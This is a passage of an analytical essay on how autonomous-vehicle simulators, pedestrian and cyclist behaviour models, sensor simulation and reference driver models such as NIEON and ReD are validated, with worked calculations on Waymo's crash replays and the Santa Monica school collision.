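The best-known public test of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A model receives one second of recorded traffic and must generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist reacting to the others. According to Waymo's current rules page, *Sim Agents*, a simulator is realistic when its distribution of outcomes matches the real one. Each scene has only one recorded outcome, so the benchmark measures how likely the simulator was to produce it.

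*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the calculation. For each feature, such as speed, the scorer sorts the simulated values for a road user into a histogram. If q(xₜ) is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value at time t, the score for that feature is

m = exp((1/T) × Σ log q(xₜ))

If the recorded speed spends half the time in a bin that holds 40% of the simulated speeds, and the other half in a bin that holds 10%, the speed score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The final score is a weighted average over all features. Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1, because its speeds are spread over several bins. In the 2023 paper, the copy scored 0.722 and the best model scored 0.645.

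Later scores come from revised versions of the benchmark, so comparisons across years are rough. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) measured 0.653 for SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, on the 2024 version. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.68 for agents trained by driving among copies of themselves, and 0.725 after regularisation. SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, scored 0.755 but had a worse collision rate. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7145 on the 2025 test server for a model whose behaviour engineers can adjust. Even in the closest of its 32 simulated versions of each scene, road users averaged 1.80 m from their recorded positions, which for a pedestrian could be the distance from the middle of the lane to the kerb.

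None of these figures measures how well a model reproduces pedestrians or cyclists, because the headline score pools them with vehicles. In an invented example where vehicles make up 90% of road users and score 0.78, and pedestrians and cyclists score 0.60, the pooled score is 0.76. Halving the score for pedestrians and cyclists would lower the pooled score only to 0.73.

Several of the rules also fit pedestrians poorly. Waymo calculates time to collision and red-light violations for vehicles only. The off-road feature records whether a road user left the driveable area at any point, so a pedestrian who starts on the pavement gets the same value whether they stay there or run into the road. The benchmark also leaves out anyone who appears after the simulation starts, such as a child hidden behind a van until the last moment.

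Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, points out that the score ignores timing. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb and then walks has the same distribution of speeds as one who walks and then stops in the middle of the road. Cornelisse also found that collisions and off-road events make up half of the score, although 4.2% of a sample of recorded trajectories contained a collision, almost certainly because of labelling errors. A policy that copied the recordings but never collided or left the road scored 0.72 and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

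Rare behaviour has even less influence on the score. With 32 versions of each scene, any behaviour that appears at all must appear in at least about 3% of them. A model in which one child in 10,000 runs into the road would therefore score practically the same as one in which no child does. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the dataset has few rare events and warns that entrants who remove simulated collisions may also be removing real behaviour. A high score is decent evidence that background traffic looks normal, but almost no evidence that the model reproduces the rare pedestrian behaviour the vehicle is being tested against.

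### Responses after a conflict has begun

Roy-Singh and colleagues take a narrower approach. They let the recording run until a conflict begins and then model only what the responder does next. It works roughly as follows:

1. Software classifies the conflict as one of 32 types and identifies the initiator and the responder.
2. It finds the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the conflict.
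3. It takes a range of reaction times and braking strengths from distributions that depend on the type of road user and conflict.
4. It simulates each combination and estimates the severity of any collision from the speed at contact.
5. It multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds them up.

The result is a "fractional collision". Suppose an ADS turns across a cycle lane and stops there, 8 m ahead of a cyclist riding at 15 km/h who can brake at 4 m/s². Braking takes 2.2 m, so the cyclist can stop in time by reacting in less than 1.4 seconds. If 80% of cyclists react in 1.3 seconds or less and the other 20% take 1.6 seconds, the conflict counts as 0.2 of a collision at about 9 km/h. A replayed cyclist would hit the car at full speed every time.

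Roy-Singh and colleagues checked the method on 17 collisions and 65 near-collisions from SHRP 2, the US study of instrumented cars. It predicted 17.15 collisions in total, within 1% of the true number, while a model in which nobody reacts predicted 34. The match is less impressive than it sounds:

| | Actual collisions | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| In the 17 collision scenes | 17 | 12.6 |
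| In the 65 near-collision scenes | 0 | 4.6 |
| Causing injury, all scenes | 10 | 14.0 |
| Causing only damage, all scenes | 7 | 3.2 |

Some disagreement within each group is expected, since a different driver might have crashed in a near miss or avoided a collision. But this makes the predicted total depend on how many near misses are in the sample. The data that Roy-Singh and colleagues drew on had 33 collisions and 497 near misses, a much higher proportion of near misses than in the test. If the method's average predictions held for all of these events, it would predict about 59 collisions instead of 33. This is only a rough check, because the 65 near misses in the test were not a random sample. On a second set of dashcam scenes, mostly collisions, the method predicted 79 collisions, but there were 131.

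The evidence for cyclists is weaker still, because neither dataset had a cyclist as the responder. In six conflicts that the simulated ADS started with cyclists, the method seemed to overestimate the chance of injury because the modelled cyclists could brake but not steer. Roy-Singh and colleagues judged that a slight change of course might have avoided contact. In the example above, a cyclist with a clear metre beside the car might ride around it, and the 0.2 collisions would disappear. Assuming that every cyclist swerves would be just as wrong, because a swerve can take a cyclist into another lane.

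### What the sensors receive

The simulations described so far only need to track where people are. A real ADS has to work that out from camera images, laser reflections and radar echoes, so a full test has to simulate these sensor inputs as well. A conventional simulator draws the scene from the camera's position, as a video game does. For lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, it traces each pulse to the first surface it hits and adds noise.

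The number of pulses that hit a person falls with the square of the distance. Take a lidar whose pulses are 0.7 degrees apart vertically and 0.35 degrees apart horizontally:

| Approximate number of lidar points | Adult, 1.7 m × 0.5 m | Child, 1.1 m × 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| At 15 m | 51 | 20 |
| At 30 m | 13 | 5 |

If a parked car hides the lower half of the child at 30 m, two or three points remain. Losing one point to a wet coat or an error in the simulator's noise model makes little difference for an adult at 15 m, but could decide whether the software detects the child. A simulator that works well for nearby adults may therefore fail for children who are further away or partly hidden.

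Neural reconstruction builds a simulated scene from a recorded drive instead of having it drawn by hand. One version, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits a huge number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs to the recording until they reproduce its camera images. Software can then show the scene from slightly different positions, but it has no information about anything the cameras didn't record, such as the far side of a van or the back of a pedestrian. Waymo (2026), announcing a new simulator, said that the images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. Changing how a pedestrian moves causes similar problems, because the blobs capture the person's recorded stride and not how the legs would look if that person stopped and turned.

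Waymo's new simulator, the Waymo World Model, generates scenes to fill such gaps. Waymo's examples include a pedestrian in a Tyrannosaurus costume. The simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge range of videos, and produces matching camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control it by changing how the car drives, by placing road users and altering the road layout, or by describing the weather, time of day or whole scene in words. It can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

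Generative models have an advantage for testing rare appearances, because fleets record few of them. But Waymo's announcement gives no figures on whether its software detects generated pedestrians as reliably as real ones. Errors in generated scenes can also be hard to see. When a reconstruction lacks data, the image is visibly smeared, whereas a generative model fills the gap with something plausible. If it tends to generate children who are slightly too large or too well lit, the tests will be too easy and nobody will notice from the images. Testers also still need a behaviour model to determine when the pedestrian steps out.

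### Measured gaps in detection

A direct test would run the same detection software on a real pedestrian and a simulated copy while varying the distance, light, occlusion and body size. Published results only partly meet this standard. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that agreement between simulation and reality worsened with distance. With an obstacle at 160 cm, the camera-based overlap fell by 16%, to 0.68, and the lidar error almost quadrupled, to 0.12 m. A car on a city street has to detect a child from at least ten times as far away, so the finding that agreement worsens with distance is more useful than the exact figures.

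*Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (Upganlawar, 2026) gives separate results for pedestrians. It describes an entry in a competition to train a detector only on synthetic lidar data and test it on real data from a roadside sensor at one intersection. The results are measured by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

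| Type of road user | Number in the test | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 953 | 0.19 |
| Trucks | 124 | 0.53 |
| Other vehicles | 470 | 0.59 |

The gap is large, but part of it comes from the scoring. A detection counted only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of their combined volume. A sideways error of 0.23 m is enough to fail a pedestrian's box 0.7 m wide, even if everything else is perfect, whereas a car's box 4.5 m long can be 1.5 m out along its length and still pass. Upganlawar concludes that the detector mostly found small objects but put them in slightly the wrong place. An ADS would still brake for a pedestrian whose estimated position is 25 cm out, but such an error could matter when the ADS has to decide whether someone is on the kerb or in the road.

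The experiment also measures something slightly different from what an ADS developer needs. Its detector was trained on simulated data and tested on real pedestrians, while a developer normally does the reverse. Without results from the same detector trained on real data, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the simulation and how much from pedestrians being small.

A high overall realism score is weak evidence that a simulator reproduces pedestrians well. The same entry's synthetic lidar data scored 0.925 out of 1 for overall similarity to the real data, close to the 0.961 scored by two sets of real data compared with each other. Much of the improvement came from correcting a detail of the file format. About 31% of the real points were laser pulses that had returned no echo, which the sensor recorded as zeros, and the synthetic data had none. Correcting this raised the realism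 score greatly but did not improve the simulated pedestrians. Image comparisons have the same weakness. An adult 30 m away fills only a little over 0.1% of a typical high-definition image, so a simulator could draw every pedestrian badly and still score well.

### Skipping the sensor

A perception error model takes the true positions of everyone in the simulated scene and returns what the ADS would probably have perceived, including missed people, wrong positions and wrong labels. It does not simulate images or laser pulses. It is much faster than running the full detection software, so it suits importance sampling, which can need tens of thousands of runs.

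The model has to reproduce how errors depend on distance, size and occlusion. It also has to reproduce how they persist, because a child who is hard to detect in one frame is usually still hard to detect in the next. Suppose the software processes ten frames per second and misses a partly hidden child in 10% of them. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance that the software misses the child throughout a particular half second, or five frames in a row, is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6%. If the misses were independent, the chance would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

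In the example of the child and the van, the car travelled at 36 km/h and stopped 2.75 m short. If it had failed to detect the child for another half second, it would have travelled 5 m further before braking and hit the child at about 22 km/h. Both versions of the error model have the same average miss rate, but one predicts this failure thousands of times more often than the other.

Developers fit error models to recordings in which they know everyone's true position. The recordings therefore limit the models' accuracy, and the models can't predict an error that the software has never made. If no recording contains a person in a dinosaur costume, an error model will treat that person as an ordinary pedestrian, while a sensor simulation could still expose a failure in the software.

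### Dummies, virtual pedestrians and headsets

Track tests replace most of the simulated parts with physical ones. The car, its brakes and its sensors are real, and only the person is artificial. Pedestrian dummies have a soft body that does little damage to the car, materials that reflect radar about as strongly as a person, and usually legs that swing. Swinging legs matter because radar measures speed through the Doppler shift, which is

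frequency shift = 2v/λ

for something approaching at speed v, where λ is the wavelength. For a typical 77 GHz car radar, each metre per second adds about 513 Hz. A walking person's legs move faster and slower than the body, so the echo contains a spread of frequencies that software can use to tell a person from a post. The effect is weakest when someone crosses at right angles, because radar only measures movement towards or away from it. A dummy on a bicycle typically has turning wheels, but its legs may not pedal.

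Dummies reproduce sudden movements less well. A belt or a low platform carries the dummy along a planned path, usually a straight line. In the Euro NCAP variant with the running dummy, it has to reach 8 km/h within 1.5 m, which takes an acceleration of only about 1.6 m/s². A person breaking into a run can easily accelerate faster. A dummy also doesn't turn its head, lean before changing direction or glance at the car, and prediction software may rely on such cues. A pass is therefore good evidence about detection and braking, but weak evidence that an ADS can anticipate what someone will do.

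Mixed reality uses a real car but adds virtual road users to its sensor data. A virtual child can stop and turn back without anyone getting hurt if the car fails. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* found that, compared with pure simulation, mixed reality raised the similarity of camera images to real ones from 0.21 to 0.93 and reduced the lidar error by over 60%. Much of a mixed-reality image can be real, so a high similarity is expected and doesn't show that the virtual objects look right. The method probably does more to make the car's physical behaviour realistic, because it uses real tyres and brakes instead of a model of them.

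Virtual reality does the reverse, with a real person facing simulated cars. A participant wearing a headset stands at a virtual kerb and decides when to cross, which lets researchers record choices that would be too dangerous to provoke on a street. Such experiments could supply the missing data on hesitation and turning back, but they are rare in research on simulator realism. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and only three used human-in-the-loop testing. The review also describes an experiment by Zofka and colleagues that placed a real pedestrian in a mixed-reality test bed.

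It is hard to predict whether people cross more boldly in a headset than on a street. They know the car can't hurt them, which should make them bolder, but distances in headsets also tend to look shorter than they are, which could make them more cautious. If a car 40 m away looks 34 m away, someone who judges by distance will wait longer. But if its speed also looks 15% lower, it will seem to take the same time to arrive, and someone who judges by time will choose as they would on the street.

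Researchers can establish whether people make the same crossing choices in a headset as on a real road only by giving the same people the same gaps in both settings. For instance, they could ask people at a real kerb when they would cross, without letting them do so. The answers would not show how fast people would walk or what they would do if the car failed to slow down. Crossing choices made in a headset are better evidence for comparing how much two situations make people hesitate than for estimating how often people step out. Children, who matter most here, may differ from the adults who usually take part in experiments.

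### When does agreement with reality count?

The standard check on a simulator is a paired test, in which engineers run a scenario on a track, rebuild it in simulation with the same software and starting conditions, and compare the two. They can compare the outcome, such as whether the car hit the dummy, or the trajectory, meaning the car's position and speed over time. Waymo has used this method with roughly 70 track tests. Under European rules, developers are expected to show that their simulations are credible.

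Agreement on the outcome is the weaker result, because two runs can both end without a collision for different reasons. Suppose the simulated ADS takes 0.3 seconds to detect the child and apply the brakes, while the real one takes 0.5 seconds. With the car at 36 km/h and braking at 8 m/s², as before, the results are:

| Distance when the child comes into view | Simulation | Track |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Stops 10.75 m short | Stops 8.75 m short |
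| 12 m | Stops 2.75 m short | Stops 0.75 m short |
| 10 m | Stops 0.75 m short | Hits at 16 km/h |
| 9 m | Hits at 7 km/h | Hits at 22 km/h |

The simulator has the same 0.2-second error in every row. In the first two rows, both runs pass, so an engineer comparing only outcomes would find perfect agreement. At 10 m the error changes the outcome, and at 9 m it triples the impact speed. Comparing trajectories would reveal the 2 m difference even in the easiest test. Engineers can therefore learn something about severe cases from mild ones, but only if the same error applies to both.

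Agreement between simulated and physical tests in easy situations often doesn't carry over to harder ones. Gentle braking doesn't test how the tyres behave at the limit of their grip, and a dummy in full view doesn't test how long the software takes to detect a half-hidden child. Running more of the same easy tests doesn't help. If 50 paired runs all agree, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below about 6%, but only for situations like those 50. If most were as easy as the 20 m case, the figure doesn't apply to the 10 m case. Engineers should therefore run most of their paired tests close to the boundary between stopping and hitting.

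Track tests and simulations also need to be repeated, because the results of both can vary between runs. If the real car stops between 0.2 m and 1.4 m short of a child dummy in ten runs, a single simulated run that stops 0.8 m short is weak evidence of accuracy. The simulator should also reproduce the spread, because a collision may occur in only one run in a hundred.

The data used for validation must also be separate from the data used to build the simulator. If engineers adjust the simulated brakes until they match 20 track runs, agreement with those runs shows only that the adjustment worked. Lambertenghi and colleagues classify these two uses of real data separately for this reason. They found that 94% of the 235 studies reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, the behaviour of the ADS, vehicle dynamics and safety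 outcomes. A simulator can have excellent images and a poor brake model, or the reverse, so a study that measures only one of them will miss a fault in the other. Even the 61 studies with broader measures don't necessarily show which errors change whether a vehicle passes a test.

Nobody can send a real child in front of a car to see whether the child freezes or jumps back, so the physical half of a paired test is impossible for human behaviour close to impact. The best substitute is a crash or near miss that an ADS fleet's sensors recorded in full. An operator could start the simulation a few seconds before the event, with the behaviour model controlling the pedestrian, and check how often the model produces something like the recorded reaction. If that reaction never appears in thousands of runs, the model is missing something that people do. If it does appear, one event still can't show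 that the model is right, because a real person might have reacted in several ways.

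## Which collisions should a competent driver have avoided?

Even in a perfectly accurate simulator, a collision doesn't show that the ADS drove badly. In the example of the child and the van, the ADS hits the child at about 7 km/h if the child comes into view 9 m ahead. A human who needed a full second to respond would hit the child at the car's full speed of 36 km/h. If the child is instead in plain view from 40 m away, and a software fault causes the ADS to hit the child at 7 km/h again, the same human would have stopped after about 16 m. Each event counts as one collision, even though no human could have matched the ADS in the first, while almost any attentive driver would have done better in the second.

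To tell such cases apart, testers use a reference driver model, which simulates a competent, attentive human driver. Xiao and colleagues used one to check generated collisions. Testers run the ADS and the model through the same scenario and compare whether each collides, and at what speed.

Which collisions count as avoidable depends on which human driver the model represents. The driver in the original crash is often too low a standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a Waymo study of fatal crashes, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) note that police reported many of the drivers involved as impaired. An average driver is a stricter standard, but the average still includes people who are looking at their phones. Waymo chose a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger, though the study acknowledges that no such person exists.

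### The two models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, describes two reference driver models as guidance on which collisions a "competent and careful" human could prevent. Both models can only brake, and they cover three kinds of conflict, all with other vehicles: a car cuts in, a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or a car ahead brakes. Neither can be used to score a pedestrian or cyclist test. However, independent researchers have compared both with real drivers, and the faults they found would matter in a pedestrian model too.

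The first is the competent and careful driver model (CCDM). For a car cutting in from the next lane, it works as follows:

1. The model ignores the other car until it has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full braking of 7.6 m/s².

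The 1.15-second delay is the same however fast the other car moves. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is 0.1 m over the line by the time the model can brake. If it swerves at 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 m over.

The second is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which predicts the paths of both vehicles and calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. One score rises when caution is needed, and the model brakes in proportion to it, at up to 4 m/s². The other rises above zero when a crash is imminent, and the model can then brake at up to 6 m/s².

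*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which a car had cut in. It replaced the human driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 ended in a collision.

| | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
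| Collisions, out of the 24 | 3 | 0 |

The CCDM braked later than the human in 27 of 34 events, and its three collisions occurred when the other car moved sideways quickly. By contrast, the FSM braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the CCDM is not the competent driver it is meant to represent and that the FSM is probably too careful.

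The CCDM collided in three of 24 events, so its true collision rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, but the delay in its braking is much better established. The human drivers avoided every collision partly because the sample contained only near-crashes. This probably matters little, since the sample was drawn from 685 events, of which only 3 were crashes. The sample excluded drivers whose distraction had contributed to the event, but a third of those included were under 25, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was no better than average. A truly careful driver should have braked earlier than most of them.

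A reference driver that reacts too slowly makes preventable collisions look unavoidable, so a poor automated driving system (ADS) can pass. One that brakes at every slight movement may avoid crashes that no human could, because it has already slowed down before the danger becomes clear. An ADS that drove as well as a careful person would then fail.

Olleja and colleagues argue that an ADS should never crash where a competent driver would not, and that it should generally brake no earlier or later than that driver would. The second requirement is harder to defend for pedestrians. An ADS that slows for a child at the kerb before most people would may annoy the driver behind, but it isn't making a safety error.

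### Response time in NIEON

Waymo's NIEON model (Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict) replaces the fixed delay with one that depends on how quickly the danger develops. In the model, a driver starts with an expectation, such as "that person will wait", and abandons it as surprising evidence builds up.

In an invented example, a driver thinks there is a 5% chance that someone at the kerb will step out. Every tenth of a second, the driver sees a movement that is several times likelier if the person is crossing than if they are waiting. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of crossing by that ratio:

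| Time since the movement began | Hesitant step (ratio 3) | Sudden run (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 s | 14% | 34% |
| 0.2 s | 32% | 84% |
| 0.3 s | 59% | 98% |
| 0.5 s | 93% | Over 99% |

A driver who brakes at 90% certainty decides after 0.3 seconds when the person runs and after 0.5 seconds when they hesitate. Moving a foot to the brake takes extra time in both cases. If the driver had started out 20% certain, as someone might outside a school, they would have decided 0.1 seconds sooner when the person hesitated.

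NIEON doesn't carry out this calculation at every moment. Analysts mark when the surprising movement begins (T₁) and when it has become unmistakable (T₂), and a formula fitted to real crashes and near-crashes gives the response time:

response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

With invented values of a = 0.6 s and b = 0.7, the model responds 0.74 seconds after a movement starts if the movement becomes clear in 0.2 seconds, and after 1.65 seconds if it takes 1.5 seconds to become clear. Waymo fits the formula separately for different types of scenario.

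After the response time, the model brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching full force in just under 0.3 seconds. Waymo also simulates the model braking while swerving left or right, and excludes any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object. The limits on braking and steering come mostly from what drivers did in real emergencies.

NIEON's most important limitation is that it takes over only once a conflict has begun. Until then, the simulated human has the same speed and position as the ADS. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to isolate the emergency response from the driving that preceded it. The comparison therefore can't show whether a careful human would have approached more slowly.

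### Replaying ten years of fatal crashes

In 2021, Waymo published simulations of its automated driving system in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, part of its service area. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know what the work was for, reconstructed 91 of the 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. Waymo excluded crashes involving unsuitable vehicles, fast roads or places where the map had changed, and simulated the remaining 72.

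The ADS took the place of one of the original drivers and drove as it normally would, while Waymo adjusted the timing so that it still met the other road user. In some crashes it took each role in turn, which made 52 simulations as the initiator and 39 as the responder. As the initiator it avoided every crash, mainly because it didn't run the red light or make whatever other mistake had started the conflict. As the responder it avoided 82%:

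| Result for the ADS as responder | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Avoided the crash without urgent braking or steering | 20 |
| Avoided it with urgent braking or steering | 12 |
| Collided despite urgent braking or steering | 4 |
| Another vehicle hit the ADS from behind | 3 |

Scanlon and colleagues then ran NIEON in the 16 conflicts that required an urgent response. Waymo first released this comparison in 2022, and SAE, an engineering society, published it in 2026, so the software in it is several years old.

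| Type of conflict | Number | Avoided by the ADS | Avoided by NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist or head-on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Vehicles at intersections | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 16 | 12 | 10 |

At most seven of the 16 conflicts involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and both drivers avoided a collision in all of them. The study therefore provides no evidence that the ADS responds better than an attentive human when a pedestrian steps out. Even if there were seven such conflicts, a driver that avoided a collision in all seven could still have a true failure rate of up to 35%.

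Scanlon and colleagues estimated the probability of a serious injury in each simulated collision from the speed and direction of impact, then added up these probabilities. Their headline result is that the total fell by 93% with the ADS and by 84% with NIEON, compared with the original crashes. Neither driver collided with a pedestrian or cyclist, so the entire difference between them comes from collisions with other vehicles turning left across the car's path.

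The evidence that the ADS did better in those left-turn conflicts is reasonable but limited. It avoided two collisions that NIEON didn't, which could easily be chance. But it also had the lower injury risk in all six conflicts where at least one of them collided, and the chance of that would be 1 in 64 if the two were equally good. The ADS did better mainly because it responded faster. In three of the six, NIEON hadn't begun to brake or steer before impact.

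In one of the six, NIEON, the model of an ideal driver, had a slightly higher injury risk than the human in the original crash because it was travelling faster. The human had been driving just below the speed limit, while NIEON was assigned the same speed as the ADS, which drove at the limit.

Scanlon and colleagues used one reconstruction of each crash, although the quality of the evidence varied. They also left out most of the surrounding traffic. To avoid overstating the ADS's performance, they assumed that every part of its software ran at nearly its slowest normal speed.

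### The Santa Monica collision

Approach speed is also central to the Santa Monica collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, adds detail to NHTSA's summary. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road, passing between it and the large SUV stopped in front of it. NHTSA had described the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB places it in the queue. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front right headlight.

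Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* put the impact speed at under 6 mph and said that, according to its peer-reviewed model (presumably NIEON), a fully attentive human driver would have made contact at about 14 mph. That difference matters a great deal to a child, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

A simple calculation shows how much quicker the ADS must have been. If both drivers brake at a steady 8 m/s² from 17 mph (7.60 m/s), the distance each covers between starting to brake and hitting the child is

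distance = (initial speed² − impact speed²) ÷ (2 × 8 m/s²)

ADS: (7.60² − 2.68²) ÷ 16 = 3.16 m

attentive human: (7.60² − 6.26²) ÷ 16 = 1.16 m

The ADS therefore started to brake 2.0 m earlier. At 7.60 m/s, that takes 0.26 seconds, or about a quarter of a second.

The modelled human's impact speed of 14 mph is very sensitive to when the driver brakes. Braking a tenth of a second sooner would have reduced it to just under 12 mph, and braking a tenth of a second later would have raised it to 16 mph. Attentive people's response times differ by more than that, but NIEON uses a single response time for each scenario. The analyst's decision about when the child's movement began could also shift the modelled braking time by a tenth of a second. The 14 mph figure should therefore come with a range, which Waymo's statement does not give.

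The same method can illustrate what a slower approach would have changed, though it does not reconstruct the collision. The illustration assumes that the ADS took 0.3 seconds to start braking and the human 0.56 seconds, and that the child came into view at a distance of about 5.4 m whatever the car's speed.

| Approach speed | ADS | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
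| 15 mph | Stops 0.6 m short | Hits at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.0 m short | Stops 0.6 m short |

At 12 mph, even the slower-reacting human stops in time, so driving 5 mph slower would have helped more than replacing an attentive human with the ADS. The 12 mph result holds for any assumed response time longer than about 0.3 seconds at the original speed. Because the impact speeds are fixed, a slower response means that the child must have been further away to begin with.

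The illustration leaves out the time brakes take to build up force, the possibility of steering, and the rounding in Waymo's figures. With braking at 6 m/s² instead of 8, the gap in response time would be 0.35 seconds. The illustration also leaves out the child's movement. She was crossing from the car's left and had nearly reached its right side, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her. If the car had driven the whole street at 12 mph, it would have been in a different place when she ran out.

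The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. A driver could obey both limits and still be going too fast past a queue of cars dropping off children. NHTSA is investigating both the car's caution and whether it kept to posted limits. Waymo's figure of 14 mph doesn't show whether a careful human would have driven at 12 mph, because the modelled human also approaches at 17 mph.

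Fault is also a separate matter. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and its crossing guard. She therefore initiated the conflict, but a careful driver would be prepared for a child running between cars outside a school.

Neither federal agency has announced a conclusion from its investigation. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its findings in March. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children, and what simulations it had run, but the answers are blank in the public text of Waymo's reply. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November 9, mentions the Santa Monica investigation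 but gives no outcome.

The same report covers a separate NHTSA inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after a software update meant to prevent them. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. NIEON would be little help in judging the decision to drive on, because it measures how well a driver escapes a conflict, not whether the driver should have caused it.

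### Can a model judge caution?

Waymo's newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), is meant to cover some of what NIEON leaves out. Waymo announced it in June 2026, after developing it with TU Delft, a Dutch university, and *Nature Communications* published the research. ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what happens close to what they expect and want. The simulated driver repeats a cycle:

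1. It predicts what other road users may do and how likely each possibility is.
2. It compares the predictions with what it sees, and updates its beliefs as surprising evidence accumulates.
3. It compares possible actions, including braking, swerving or both, and chooses the one with the best expected outcome.

NIEON mainly predicts when a person will respond, whereas ReD also predicts what they will do and can revise that response as the situation develops. Waymo says ReD needs no manual annotation, so testers can run it on thousands of scenarios. Analysts would also no longer have to judge when a surprise began.

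Waymo also says that ReD can anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict. Such a model could in principle choose its own speed when approaching the Santa Monica queue. But the result would depend on the probability it assigned to a child running out, and on how it weighed that risk against a few seconds' delay. Researchers would have to check both against the real behaviour of careful drivers passing schools.

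The published evidence supports more limited uses. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the research, tested whether the model could reproduce drivers' choice of manoeuvre, reaction times and collision rates in three very different scenarios. Waymo's announcement gives no results for pedestrians or cyclists, so it offers little reason to trust ReD's results in cases such as a child running out from behind a van.

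Success with cars may not carry over to pedestrians. One of the cues in the model is looming, the rate at which an object grows in the driver's view. For an object of width w at distance d, with the gap closing at speed v, the rate is approximately

looming = w × v ÷ d²

A pedestrian 0.5 m wide looms less than a third as fast as a car 1.8 m wide at the same distance and closing speed. The pedestrian has to be about half as far away to loom equally fast. When someone steps out from the side, their movement across the driver's view is probably a stronger cue than looming. A model can include both cues, but only data on drivers' responses to pedestrians can show whether the cues are weighted correctly.

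### Who owns the models

Waymo owns NIEON, developed ReD with TU Delft, and uses such models to judge its own ADS. It also uses NIEON as a pass mark in its wider test programme. In the Chandler study, Waymo also ran the simulator and wrote the paper. Waymo has a commercial interest in a reference driver that its ADS can beat, and a difference of a tenth of a second in the model's response time can noticeably change the comparison, though this doesn't make the results wrong. The CCDM raises a similar problem, because its main background document comes from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association, and the regulation doesn't explain how the parameter values were chosen.

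Waymo responds that an always-attentive driver is a stricter standard than the real population of drivers, and that trying to beat it will keep improving the ADS. It also says it is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on how to use such models. It has released ReD's research code under a licence that allows non-commercial research, including published benchmarks.

Outsiders can use the code to test ReD on near-crashes, much as Olleja and colleagues tested the UN models. To check the 14 mph figure for Santa Monica, they would also need the car's recordings of when the child came into view and how she moved.

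## How does one operator combine the sources, and does passing predict road safety?

For its Collision Avoidance Testing, Waymo builds one large set of simulated tests from crash records, naturalistic recordings, staged encounters and fleet data. It runs these tests before it lets its software drive without a human driver in a new area. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account found of any such programme. Its figures describe the launch in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, on streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph. The version that SAE published under the same title (Kusano, 2026) covers the same two cities, so the figures may not match what Waymo runs today.

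The programme covers conflicts that someone else starts and that the ADS can escape only by braking or steering urgently. It leaves out sensor failures and other faults in the vehicle, which Waymo tests separately.

### From a scenario language to 13,000 tests

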